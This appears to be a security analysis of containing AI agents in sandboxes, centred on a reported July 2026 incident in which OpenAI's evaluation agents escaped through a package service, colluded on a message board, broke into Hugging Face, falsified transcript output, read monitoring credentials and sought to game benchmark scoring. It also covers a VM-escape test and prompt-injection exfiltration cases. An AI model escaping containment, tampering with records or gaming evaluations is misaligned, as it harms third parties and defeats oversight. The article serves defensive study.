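For now, an operator should assume that somebody with a strong model and a moderate budget can find a way through a shared kernel. There isn't enough evidence to say that every shared-kernel sandbox can be defeated this way, because nobody has published a test of the 948 exploits against a tight filter. Filtering also becomes more valuable as flaws become cheaper to find, because it can block flaws that nobody has reported yet. But the case for relying on a filter alone is weaker than it was before the October run. Sandboxes that don't share the host's kernel avoid much of the problem. Bugcrowd lists several that Copy Fail did not affect, including Firecracker.

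An agent doing ordinary work also has fewer resources than OpenAI's pipeline had. To find a new flaw, it would probably have to read large amounts of kernel code and test its ideas on a similar kernel, all on the operator's account. A coding agent that suddenly spent hundreds of dollars studying kernel memory management would be easy to notice, and a spending limit might stop it before it succeeded. The limit wouldn't help if the agent could download an existing exploit, as the agents at OpenAI did. Operators therefore need a kernel with the latest fixes and a sandbox that can't reach sites where exploits are available.

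## The July 2026 break-out from OpenAI's evaluation environment

OpenAI built its evaluation environment to keep agents off the internet. When agents there used the IPv6 exploit on 19 July, other OpenAI agents had been reaching the public internet for eleven days and had already broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report in August with a dated account of the incident. We can use it to work out which layers of containment held and how much depended on the kernel.

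### The intended design

The agents were working on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran it without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products, so containing the agents depended on the environment.

Each run had its own container, with a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer. OpenAI controlled the network separately, so an agent that took over its container would still face the network restrictions. Some tasks allowed no internet access, and others allowed limited browsing through a cache with central rules.

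Software packages normally come from public websites. To avoid giving the containers access to those sites, OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a JFrog product that downloads and stores packages. The containers could connect to Artifactory, which could connect to the internet. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated", with network access only for installing packages.

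The weak point was that Artifactory was connected both to every agent and to the internet. Many runs also used the same Artifactory credential. At OpenAI's invitation, researchers from METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) point out that Artifactory doesn't isolate its users from one another. Agents that were supposed to work alone could see each other's activity there and began leaving notes.

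### From the container to the internet

| Date | Layer | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 July | Limits on what Artifactory would fetch | Failed: agents reached the public internet |
| 9 July | The agent's container | Failed: two agents separately became root in the virtual machine around it |
| 9 July | Outbound network controls | Refused a direct connection, but the agent got out through Artifactory |
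| 13 July | Artifactory's own access controls | Failed: agents ran code on the service and became its administrators |
| 19 July | The kernel of a machine running Artifactory | Failed: agents became root on the machine |
| 19 July | Permissions in the surrounding cluster | Failed: agents gained administrator rights over the cluster |

Agents reached the internet on 8 July by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, less than two days after OpenAI brought a rebuilt copy online. Artifactory was a confused deputy, since it had wider network access than the agents and used it at their request. A kernel rule limiting each container to approved addresses would not have stopped this, because Artifactory was an approved address.

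OpenAI doesn't explain how the two agents became root on 9 July. They may have used a kernel flaw, a configuration mistake or something else. They escaped their containers but probably not the virtual machine, since OpenAI doesn't report that either agent reached the host.

One of these agents then tried to connect to the internet directly, and the outbound controls blocked it, as intended. Root can normally change the network settings of its own virtual machine, so OpenAI presumably enforced the block outside the machine. But the agent could still reach Artifactory, and used it to get out.

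OpenAI's July statement described a different order of events, in which agents exploited the flaw in Artifactory, then gained privileges and moved through the research environment until they found a machine with internet access. In the August report, they were on the internet a day before any of them became root in the virtual machine. The August report is probably right, since it draws on a longer investigation, and if so, the agents didn't need root to reach the internet.

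The number of agents made every layer harder to defend. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them. About 1,200 found an improvised message board in Artifactory and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so a method that one agent discovered could quickly reach hundreds of others. Many were also stuck on tasks that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests. Those tasks made up 198 of the benchmark's 898, but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

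Between 10 and 13 July, about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 production servers by using credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online and exploiting flaws in the company's systems. They gained root access on at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI first said the agents wanted the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked so that they could fool it.

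Escaping the container also let some agents falsify part of the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which the output shown didn't come from the command shown. All the cases they noticed were small tests, and the steps that set up the deception were still visible in the transcripts. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That seems inconsistent with the false entries in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless the monitors use a different record.

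### The kernel flaw on 19 July

Once agents could run code inside Artifactory, some found that the machine it ran on had a kernel with the IPv6 flaw, CVE-2026-53362. They downloaded a published exploit, adapted it to the machine and became root.

By then the flaw was well known. According to UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement*, an independent researcher had submitted a working demonstration on 4 July, 15 days before the agents used the flaw. Oracle's *CVE-2026-53362* rates its severity 7.8 out of 10, says an attacker needs only local access and low privileges to exploit it, and dates one of Oracle's fixes to 15 July. AhnLab's *Linux Kernel Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-53362)* lists fixed versions for five kernel series, from 6.1 to 7.1.

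OpenAI doesn't give the machine's kernel version or distribution, so we can't tell how long a fix had been available for it. Still, the attack was foreseeable, and the machine wasn't updated in time. An operator who waited for official evidence of attacks would have updated even later. The security company Corgea (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 27 August, more than five weeks after the agents used it.

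The agents launched this exploit from the container of Artifactory, the package service, not from one of their own sandboxes, so even a perfect seccomp filter or Landlock policy on the sandboxes would not have applied to it. *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, by the container specialists at iximiuz Labs, advises operators to stop running untrusted workloads on a shared kernel. That is good advice, but many operators would have classed Artifactory as trusted software and left it on the shared kernel.

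The agents needed more than root on one machine to control the whole cluster. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which summarises a talk by OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference, reports that after becoming root, the agents collected credentials and exploited service accounts, the identities that programs use within the cluster. Some of these accounts had more rights than they needed. SC Media likewise attributes the agents' control of the cluster to the combination of the kernel flaw, the stolen credentials and the badly configured accounts.

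OpenAI's technical report doesn't mention eBPF, Linux security modules, SELinux, AppArmor or seccomp, so we can't count the incident as a failure of any of them. The machine may have had some of these protections, since container platforms often include them, and OpenAI's monitoring tool may have used eBPF, as many such tools do. An attacker can use this flaw to bypass SELinux, as Red Hat warned, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the machine had an SELinux policy. It also doesn't say whether the adapted exploit needed a user namespace, which a security module could have blocked.

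### Credentials for the monitoring tool

On the same day, agents used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from a central store. These included Artifactory's master keys and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. The tool was meant to catch agents that got past the other layers, but its credentials were in the same store as those for systems it was watching.

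OpenAI doesn't explain what the sensor credentials allowed or report that any agent used them. They might have been useful only for connecting a sensor, or they might have let an agent change what the tool recorded. The tool raised an alert more than two hours before the agents read the secrets, so the agents hadn't silenced it before that alert.

It isn't clear that the kernel flaw exposed these credentials. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists them among the results of the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems. In OpenAI's table of events, though, the agents read the credentials at 14:43 UTC and gained root through the kernel flaw at 15:59. But in the conference account that Willison summarises, the agents used the kernel exploit before they collected credentials.

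The agents may have become root on another machine earlier in the day. Or the secrets may have come from a separate run, in which agents based on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage. These agents used it to become Artifactory administrators again, which didn't require the kernel flaw. OpenAI's account describes the access to the cluster and its secrets store immediately after this run, but the wording is consistent with either explanation.

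Outside investigators haven't resolved the question. Wijk and colleagues examined a period that didn't include the events of 19 July, and their agreement with OpenAI left the effectiveness of its safeguards out of the review's scope.

### How OpenAI judged the alerts

OpenAI staff noticed parts of the problem around 26 May, when agents first used Artifactory to reach the internet. An internal team saw an agent on a message board and agents going online without permission. OpenAI doesn't say what the team did about it.

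Agents became administrators of Artifactory on 26 June. The next day, the monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but people who expect a hacking evaluation to produce hostile-looking traffic could easily have underestimated the activity.

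The agents' heavy use brought Artifactory down on 4 July. This time responders found the administrator-level compromise, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the flaw and reported it to JFrog. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem.

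OpenAI had fixed the flaw it knew about, but it still gave highly persistent agents access to a complicated, internet-connected service. Willison (2026) notes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that a later version of Artifactory fixed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't grasped the message board's significance in early July. Responders had already identified the board on 27 June, so the information either didn't reach those leaders or didn't alarm them.

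OpenAI missed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. After Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found the connection to its own agents on 20 July. Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the monitoring was inadequate.

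The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the evaluation came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. According to OpenAI's table, the agents read the 956 secrets, became root through the kernel flaw and started a privileged container in the cluster during those five and a half hours. A faster response to the alert could have prevented much of the damage to OpenAI's own systems.

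On 16 November, California sued OpenAI. The state claims that poor security practices made the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that the suit targets a problem every major AI lab faces (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

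Agents had used Artifactory to reach the internet six weeks earlier, which supports California's claim about the escape route. There was also some warning about the target, because agents had used exposed Hugging Face credentials in other runs in May, although OpenAI has found no evidence connecting that activity to the July attack. It is less clear how much of this OpenAI's staff knew at the time, because the company reconstructed many of the events afterwards.

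### How much of the failure was the kernel's

If no kernel in OpenAI's research environment had contained an exploitable flaw, agents might not have gained root access on 9 July. They would still have reached the internet through Artifactory on 8 July, and could still have attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says that the actions against its own infrastructure, including the kernel exploit, did not contribute to the Hugging Face compromise.

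The kernel mattered more on 19 July, because without the kernel flaw the agents in Artifactory's container would have needed another way onto the host machine. They might have found one, given the credentials and excessive permissions around them.

Removing the agents' access to Artifactory would have changed far more. They would have lost their main message board, their main route to the internet and the position from which they attacked the kernel. Some runs might still have got out through the browsing cache, since agents had also misused it in May. But the agent that became root and tried to connect directly on 9 July would probably have stayed offline.

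OpenAI paused the evaluation for a few days to fix one flaw. It would probably have prevented the July attack if it had stopped the evaluation on 27 June and not resumed it until it had replaced Artifactory. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. It made that estimate with hindsight, but the agents were discussing their plans openly during the period the estimate covers.

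The shared service and OpenAI's response to the warnings were therefore mostly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, and the kernel contributed very little. The outdated kernel, stored credentials, excessive permissions and slow response all contributed to the compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's emergency measures on 20 July addressed more than the kernel. The company moved all the research containers into microVMs, cut off their outbound network access and blocked Artifactory, which it later removed from the environment.

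## Trail of Bits' test of virtual machines against an AI agent

The usual advice about kernel flaws is to give each agent its own kernel, and OpenAI followed it when it moved its research containers into microVMs. An agent that exploits its kernel then controls only its own virtual machine. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes an August 2026 test of this protection. A researcher at the security company told GPT-5.6 Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to break out of the kind of virtual machine the researcher normally uses for agents. The model escaped twice and crashed the host on another attempt.

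### What a virtual machine separates and what it shares

A virtual machine lets one computer, the host, run a second system, the guest, as if the guest had its own computer. The guest has its own kernel, and the processor confines that kernel to memory the host has set aside for it. An agent that becomes root through a flaw like GhostLock therefore controls the guest, but still can't read the host's files or reach other guests.

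Copy Fail worked by altering the shared page cache. E2B, which sells sandboxes for agents, says its service wasn't affected because each sandbox has its own page cache. An attacker would also have needed a way out of the virtual machine. E2B is describing its own product, but the reasoning is sound.

No useful guest is completely cut off from its host, though. On a Linux host, a part of the kernel called KVM runs the guest and takes over when the guest tries something it can't do directly on the processor. An ordinary program on the host imitates the guest's hardware. QEMU, a common choice, can imitate many devices, while Firecracker imitates only a few. The guest's network traffic also passes through software on the host. An agent can send unexpected input to all of this code, and a mistake in any of it may let the agent escape. A virtual machine still exposes much less code to attack than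 a container, where the agent makes its system calls directly to the host's kernel.

People often share folders with the guest as well, so the agent can work on their files. SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability*, a July brief based on another outlet's story, reports that researchers at Accomplish AI got Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent out of a Linux virtual machine on a Mac. They used a flaw that lets an ordinary Linux user become root. A Linux flaw can't have affected the Mac's own kernel, so it presumably gave the agent control of only the guest. The brief doesn't explain the next step, but Accomplish AI advises users to restrict folder access, which suggests that the agent reached the Mac through shared folders. If so, the virtual machine itself worked, but the set-up gave the agent access to too many of the owner's files.

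AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) explains that a companion program, the jailer, restricts the Firecracker process on the host with ordinary Linux security features, in case somebody gets out of the guest. Firecracker is easier to confine with those features than an agent is. It only does a few things, so its policy can be very strict, whereas a coding agent may need to run almost anything.

Both parts have had flaws. In its January bulletin, AWS describes one in the jailer that could let an attacker overwrite files on the host. In a later bulletin, AWS describes a flaw that Anthropic reported in an optional Firecracker feature, which the default configuration doesn't use.

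### The set-up

Trail of Bits had early access to GPT-5.6 Cyber through Patch the Planet, OpenAI's project on open-source software. The researcher told the agent that it was in a capture-the-flag contest, a hacking exercise won by reading a particular file. To win, it had to break out of a QEMU virtual machine. It could do anything inside the guest.

The agent started on the host and logged in to the guest from there, because the researcher expected escape attempts to crash the guest, which would have cut off an agent running inside it. The agent could have cheated by using its position on the host, but the researcher accepted this risk because the machine held nothing important and any final exploit could be audited.

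The host was a development machine running Debian 12, the previous stable release of Debian Linux, which keeps older versions of most software and adds selected fixes to them. The researcher had also switched off kernel protections that guard against speculative execution attacks but slow the machine somewhat. And the machine ran a print server, which a computer dedicated to sandboxes wouldn't need.

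### Three rounds

About an hour into the first round, the agent crashed the host while trying to exploit Januscape, a kernel flaw that researchers had disclosed a few weeks earlier. The agent had worked out that the host was vulnerable and, since nobody had published an exploit, wrote its own. Trail of Bits counts this as one of three escapes, which is generous because the agent never read the file. The researcher had no doubt that the agent would have succeeded with more work.

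The researcher then installed the latest kernel that Debian 12 offered. In the second round, the agent escaped through two flaws in a library that handles the guest's networking. Only one had a CVE number, because developers had fixed the other as an ordinary bug. Neither fix had reached Debian 12, and the researcher hadn't known what the library was.

For the third round, the researcher compiled the newest versions of QEMU and the networking library, leaving out features the virtual machine didn't need. The agent worked for about 12 hours, gave up on several approaches, and escaped by combining four flaws. Three were previously unknown. Developers had already fixed the fourth in the main version of Linux, but not in Debian's kernel, because nobody had recognised the flaw as a security problem.

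So even in the last round the agent used a flaw that somebody had already fixed. Distributions like Debian 12 have to choose which fixes to copy into their older versions, and they can easily overlook one that carries no security label. A capable agent can read the public history of changes and work out that a routine fix closes a security hole. Trail of Bits concludes that a distribution with rapid updates is "now a requirement". That is probably right for anyone running capable agents, although new code also brings new flaws, as with the 2021 verifier error. A fully current kernel would have broken the combination that the agent used in the third round, but the agent might well have found another, since it had discovered several previously unknown flaws that it didn't use.

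### AppArmor and Firecracker held

Before it escaped in the third round, the agent attacked the host's print server, which had a known flaw and was reachable over the network. AppArmor blocked the attack by denying the print server access to the files the agent needed. AppArmor has had serious flaws of its own, but here it worked as intended, limiting the damage an attacker could do by misusing a privileged service. Its rules for the print server had no effect on the route the agent later used to escape. Some tools for managing virtual machines confine QEMU with a similar profile, but Trail of Bits doesn't say whether QEMU was confined this way in its test.

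Leaving out features helped too. The agent found a flaw in QEMU that it couldn't use because the virtual machine had no display.

The agent noticed that the processor protections were missing and tried to exploit this to read the host's memory, but the method was too unreliable to be useful.

The researcher also tested the agent against Firecracker. The agent froze the machine again, using more kernel flaws that developers had already fixed in the main version of Linux, but it didn't escape. On a shared server, freezing the machine would still be a serious attack because it would stop every guest on the host. Trail of Bits thinks the agent might have escaped with more time, but calls Firecracker "obviously a substantially harder target". The post doesn't give the length of this attempt, so the agent's failure to escape is only modest evidence that Firecracker would hold.

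### What one researcher's machine can show

The post's title covers all virtual machines, which is more than the test can support. The more careful conclusion in the text is that an "off-the-shelf VM" isn't enough. The result applies almost directly to a developer who runs agents in QEMU on an everyday computer, because the researcher was doing the same.

A commercial sandbox service, by contrast, can remove unneeded services, keep the processor protections on and update faster. It would also notice hosts freezing. In the test, the researcher's main job was to restart the machine by hand after each freeze, which let the agent keep trying an attack that the freeze had just exposed. A service that shut down a customer's sandbox after one suspicious crash might have ended the attempt within the first hour.

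Starting on the host may also have helped the agent, because it could have looked up the host's kernel version, settings and installed software there. An agent inside the guest would have to guess some of these. The post says that the agent detected them but not how. Many real systems keep the agent's controlling software outside the sandbox, so it is realistic that the agent survived when the guest crashed. But those systems normally let the agent run commands only inside the sandbox.

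The model was told to escape, so the test measured whether it could break out and gives little evidence of how often an agent would try without being told. Some of OpenAI's agents had already tried in July without such an instruction, under pressure from tasks they couldn't solve. An attacker could also use a prompt injection to tell an agent to escape.

Trail of Bits made only a few attempts with one model, so it can't give a success rate. Operators can still draw the main conclusion, because several of the flaws were real, new, and in widely used software. OpenAI has since released an even stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber.

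### Vercel's challenge to outside researchers

At about the same time, Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, invited attacks on a much harder target: Vercel Sandbox, its service for running untrusted code. Vercel (2026) announced that it would pay up to $1 million in total to researchers who could break out of the sandbox between 18 August and 1 September. The most it would pay for one report was $50,000, for a flaw that let an attacker read or change another customer's data.

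Each Vercel sandbox is a container inside a Firecracker microVM, on a physical server rented from Amazon. Vercel treats only the microVM as a security boundary. It assumes that the code inside is hostile and already controls the guest's kernel, so it offered no reward for escaping only the container. The network controls run on the host, where the guest can't change them. They check outgoing connections against the customer's rules and can add passwords or keys to a request after it leaves the microVM.

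Vercel's chief technology officer had also tested the sandbox by having an open-weight model with no safeguards attack it. The model didn't escape, but it mapped the guest's kernel, built a virtual machine for experiments, and wrote a fuzzer.

Yibelo writes in *PwnEscape* that the challenge produced a single Critical finding, which Yibelo's company, pwn.ai, reported. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) gives the details from Vercel's published findings. The flaw (CVE-2026-99999) let code in a guest read the host's memory, about 32 bytes at a time, and Yibelo demonstrated this on Vercel's live service. On pwn.ai's own machines, which Yibelo had set up to match Vercel's, the flaw also crashed the host and eventually gave root access to it. According to Vercel, none of the reports it received involved access to customers' data.

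The flaw was in the Linux kernel's networking code, which runs on the host. Vercel's chief executive first called it a KVM flaw, as Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reported, but later accounts agree that neither KVM nor Firecracker was at fault. The Hacker News therefore writes that the flaw is not in the "wall" between customers, but this distinction makes little difference to a customer. The host's kernel has to handle the guest's traffic, so it is part of that wall and of a microVM's trusted computing base.

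An AI model did much of the work, as in the Trail of Bits test. Yibelo told The Hacker News that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the "primary reasoning engine", while people directed the research and checked the findings on real systems. The team found the flaw within three days.

Two weeks of open competition produced one Critical finding, which is far better than the result for the researcher's desktop. Other such flaws may have gone unreported, because Vercel accepted only working demonstrations and anyone with a full escape could perhaps have sold it elsewhere for more than $50,000.

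Some operators got the fix sooner than others. Yibelo says that Vercel moved quickly to protect its customers and warned other affected providers. But AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026) shows that its users could get fixed kernels only as test versions on 16 October, when pwn.ai's technical account was already public. The flaw affected AlmaLinux 8, 9 and 10. The fix was also deliberately partial, as its author at Red Hat acknowledged.

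### Later escapes

Firecracker contained GPT-5.6 Cyber, but soon afterwards, on 8 November, OpenNET's *Выход из виртуального окружения Firecracker* (2026) reported that pwn.ai had published a way to use the same networking flaw to escape Firecracker and run code as root on the host. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* says the result undercuts "defence-in-depth sandboxing". The jailer can't be relied on to stop such an escape because it depends on the same host kernel. Hosts with the October fix are presumably safe from this attack.

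Also in November, The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reported a flaw in KVM itself. Researchers used it from inside a guest to read 127 GB of memory on a host belonging to the cloud company DigitalOcean. The flaw affects hosts with AMD processors and nested virtualization, a feature that lets a guest run its own virtual machines. Few agents need that feature, so many operators could switch it off.

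An agent may not have to attack the virtual machine. When Vercel announced the challenge, it wrote that agents need only "one network path the security model failed to account for", which is how OpenAI's agents had reached the internet. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that the security startup AIR later found a way for an agent in Vercel Sandbox to send data beyond its approved destinations by exploiting how the network filter handles digital certificates. Yibelo says that pwn.ai reported a separate network escape during the challenge.

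## What defence in depth would require

Defence in depth means protecting a system with several layers, so that an attacker who gets past one still has to get past the next. This works only if the layers fail independently. In the November escape, Firecracker's virtual machine and jailer failed together because both depended on the host's kernel.

### Why counting layers misleads

As a hypothetical example, if an agent has a 10% chance of getting past each of two layers and the failures are independent, its chance of getting past both is 10% of 10%, or 1%.

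If half of each layer's failures have the same cause, such as a flaw in a kernel that both depend on, there is a 5% chance that this cause defeats both layers at once, which engineers call common-cause failure. The chance that both fail for separate reasons is only about 0.3%. The total is about 5.3%, more than five times the figure for independent layers.

A third layer with the same weakness would lower the figure only from 5.3% to 5.0%, whereas one that didn't depend on that kernel would lower it to about 0.5%.

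Even the better figure understates the risk if the attacker can keep trying. When thousands of agents share their discoveries, as OpenAI's did in July, only one of them has to succeed.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives a real example of how counting layers can mislead. The company's Cowork assistant was designed to run in a virtual machine on the user's computer, with six main isolation mechanisms. Only two are enforced outside the guest's kernel, so only those two would survive if the agent became root in the guest. Anthropic knew this and deliberately kept the other four simple, but a customer told only that there were "six layers" would overestimate the protection.

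Layers can share things other than a kernel. OpenAI kept its monitoring tool's credentials in the same store as those of systems the tool monitored. In its incident report, OpenAI now advises organisations to assume that models will attack the security controls themselves, and to have further safeguards ready for that case.

### Fewer reachable kernel features

The easiest layer to add is attack-surface reduction, which means removing the agent's access to code it doesn't need. Methods include seccomp filters, security-module policies and building the kernel without unnecessary drivers. Such restrictions can stop exploits that nobody planned for, as in Red Hat's Fragnesia test.

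All these restrictions depend on the kernel they protect, so a flaw like GhostLock could defeat the whole set.

The main drawback of removing features is that some software stops working. Other isolation tools may need those features. For example, some containers rely on user namespaces, although iximiuz Labs warns that using them to strengthen containers "may actually worsen the situation".

Restrictions can also make human oversight more useful. Anthropic found that people using its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of its requests for permission, and paid less attention as the requests piled up. It then added a sandbox that uses the operating system's controls to limit where the agent can write and to block network access by default. The agent could do more without asking, and requests fell by 84%.

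### A separate kernel: gVisor or a microVM

gVisor, Google's open-source sandbox, is an alternative to a microVM. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, an ordinary program called the Sentry intercepts the agent's system calls and carries them out with its own code, never passing a call straight through to the host. The Sentry is written in Go, a language that prevents many of the memory errors common in C, and it leaves out rarely used specialised features.

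When the agent opens a file, the Sentry gets it from a helper process called the Gofer. The Sentry can't open host files itself unless the operator uses an option called directfs, and it normally can't create network sockets on the host. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* adds that Linux's own isolation features confine the Sentry. An agent that took over the Sentry could therefore still attack only a small part of the host's kernel.

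This design has protected gVisor from at least one serious Linux flaw. gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020) describes how an attacker could escape from an ordinary container by exploiting the flaw, an error in a fast method of receiving network packets. gVisor's developers argue more generally that an independent version of a system call is unlikely to have the same bug as the original.

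But the Sentry can have bugs too. Nabla Containers' *Discussing Exploitation and Priv Escalation* (2018) analyses an exploit in which one program wrote to the memory of another in the same gVisor sandbox. The exploit didn't reach the host, but it is a good reason to give each agent a separate sandbox.

It isn't obvious which design is safer. gVisor has no imitated devices for an agent to attack, and its developers point out that imitating a device can take more complicated code than handling a simple system call. But gVisor leaves more of the everyday work to the host, including much of the file reading and writing. In *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, NVIDIA prefers full virtualization and calls gVisor's guarantees "different and potentially weaker", but doesn't cite a test that compares them. Firecracker held in Trail of Bits' test,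 but that result isn't evidence about gVisor.

With either design, the host's kernel still handles the agent's network traffic, and the flaw behind the Firecracker escape was in that part of the kernel. The agent also shares the host's processor. gVisor's developers mention POPSS, a flaw in how system software handled certain processor events. An attacker only needed to run code on the machine, without making any particular system call, and the flaw affected the Xen hypervisor as well as ordinary kernels. Separate kernels gave little protection because their developers had made the same mistake.

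gVisor makes some system calls slower, and programs that need a missing feature won't run. A virtual machine takes time to start and may keep a second copy of data that the host already has in memory. It can also fail to start, which made Anthropic's Cowork unusable when the whole agent ran inside one. Anthropic moved the software that controls the agent out to the user's computer and kept only the execution of code in the virtual machine. It considers the effect on security minimal, because code that the agent runs still faces the same restrictions.

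### Network and credential limits on another machine

In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt asked Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, Anthropic's other safeguards had nothing unusual to detect. The company concludes that only limits on file and network access could have stopped the attack.

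Limits on network access are strongest when they're enforced on a machine the agent can't control. An agent with root in a virtual machine can change the guest's firewall, and one that escapes can change the host's. A separate gateway has its own kernel, so an agent that exploits a flaw to take control of the host would still need another flaw, either in the gateway or in a service the gateway lets it reach, to get around the limits.

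The gateway can also add credentials to the agent's requests, as OpenShell's does. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends this, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. However, the agent can still misuse a service while it has access to it.

Data can still leak through approved destinations. Cowork had to contact Anthropic's servers, so its proxy allowed that address. An outside researcher hid instructions in a file in the user's folder, along with a key to the researcher's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The proxy checked the address but not whose account would receive the files.

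Anthropic now blocks requests that don't carry the virtual machine's own session token. The check runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't otherwise tell which requests come from Cowork. An agent that became root there might be able to get around the check, so the virtual machine isn't the safest place for it, though it is the most convenient.

Someone has to maintain the list of allowed addresses, and each gap in it interrupts the agent's work. The gateway is also more software that can fail. In Anthropic's products, the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor had all held up, but the proxy the company wrote had not. That is a good reason to use established components, though the later escapes from Firecracker are a reason not to depend on any one of them.

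### Monitoring that the agent can't alter

An agent with root can delete its machine's logs or stop the programs that write them, so at least some records must be kept elsewhere. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends that agents have no write access to logs, that a person approve any request to delete a log, and that several independent monitoring systems check one another.

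Independent records can come from the service that runs the model, which can store the agent's instructions, replies and written reasoning, and from a gateway, which can log the agent's connections. If the agent reports that it is running tests while the gateway records an upload to an unfamiliar server, someone should investigate. Comparing records might also have exposed the false command output that some of OpenAI's agents produced in July.

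Isolation can get in the way of monitoring. Some of Anthropic's business customers asked why their security software couldn't monitor what Cowork was doing. The virtual machine that contained the agent also kept that software out. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. An operator could install a sensor inside the virtual machine, where it would record more, but an agent with root could interfere with it. It makes sense to monitor from both inside and outside the virtual machine, and to trust the outside record when the two disagree.

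Monitoring is useful only if somebody acts on it quickly, which OpenAI failed to do on 19 July. An automatic response would be faster, but false alarms would interrupt legitimate work.

### Short-lived environments and fast patching

A sandbox that runs for months can collect passwords, private code and tools from earlier jobs. NVIDIA suggests deleting it after each task, or rebuilding it on a schedule, such as weekly for virtual machines. This also removes anything an attacker has left inside, and the replacement can start with an updated kernel. But a new sandbox takes some time to start, and the agent loses anything it hasn't saved elsewhere.

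Rebuilding one part of a system doesn't help if the agent can leave data in another. OpenAI's rebuild of Artifactory in early July wiped out the agents' message board, but within three days agents had made a new one by writing messages as directory names. Anthropic warns of a similar problem with agents that keep notes between sessions. If a malicious instruction gets into the notes, the agent reads it again every time it starts.

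Patching addresses the shared cause itself, but only once someone has found the flaw and released a fix. An operator has to update the guest, the host, the software that runs the virtual machines, the gateway and any service the agent can reach. When a host restarts with a new kernel, its sandboxes have to stop or move to another machine.

AI is now finding so many flaws that patching can't be the only defence. *Frontier AI* (2026), guidance on this problem from New Zealand's cybersecurity agency, NCSC-NZ, still calls effective security controls "the best line of defence". The agent also shouldn't control the updates. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime turns off its security updates to avoid restarts.

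### Guarding a kernel from below, or proving it correct

A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, can also help protect the kernel inside a virtual machine. It controls which parts of memory the virtual machine can change or run code from, and the kernel inside can't override it. The hypervisor can therefore keep the kernel's code unchanged and block code from anywhere else. Windows has such a feature, called memory integrity. In 2023 Salaün, who created Landlock, proposed a Linux version called Heki.

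This would stop an intruder from changing the kernel's code or adding new code, as some rootkits do. It would protect the kernel's data much less, because that data has to change constantly. For example, the kernel legitimately changes a process's user ID when someone switches accounts. The hypervisor detects only a write to memory, and usually can't determine whether a proper request or a bug caused it. An exploit that changes the attacking process's identity, which Red Hat says is possible with the IPv6 flaw, could still work. The operator could lock data that rarely changes, such as a fixed security policy, but would then have to restart the machine to update it.

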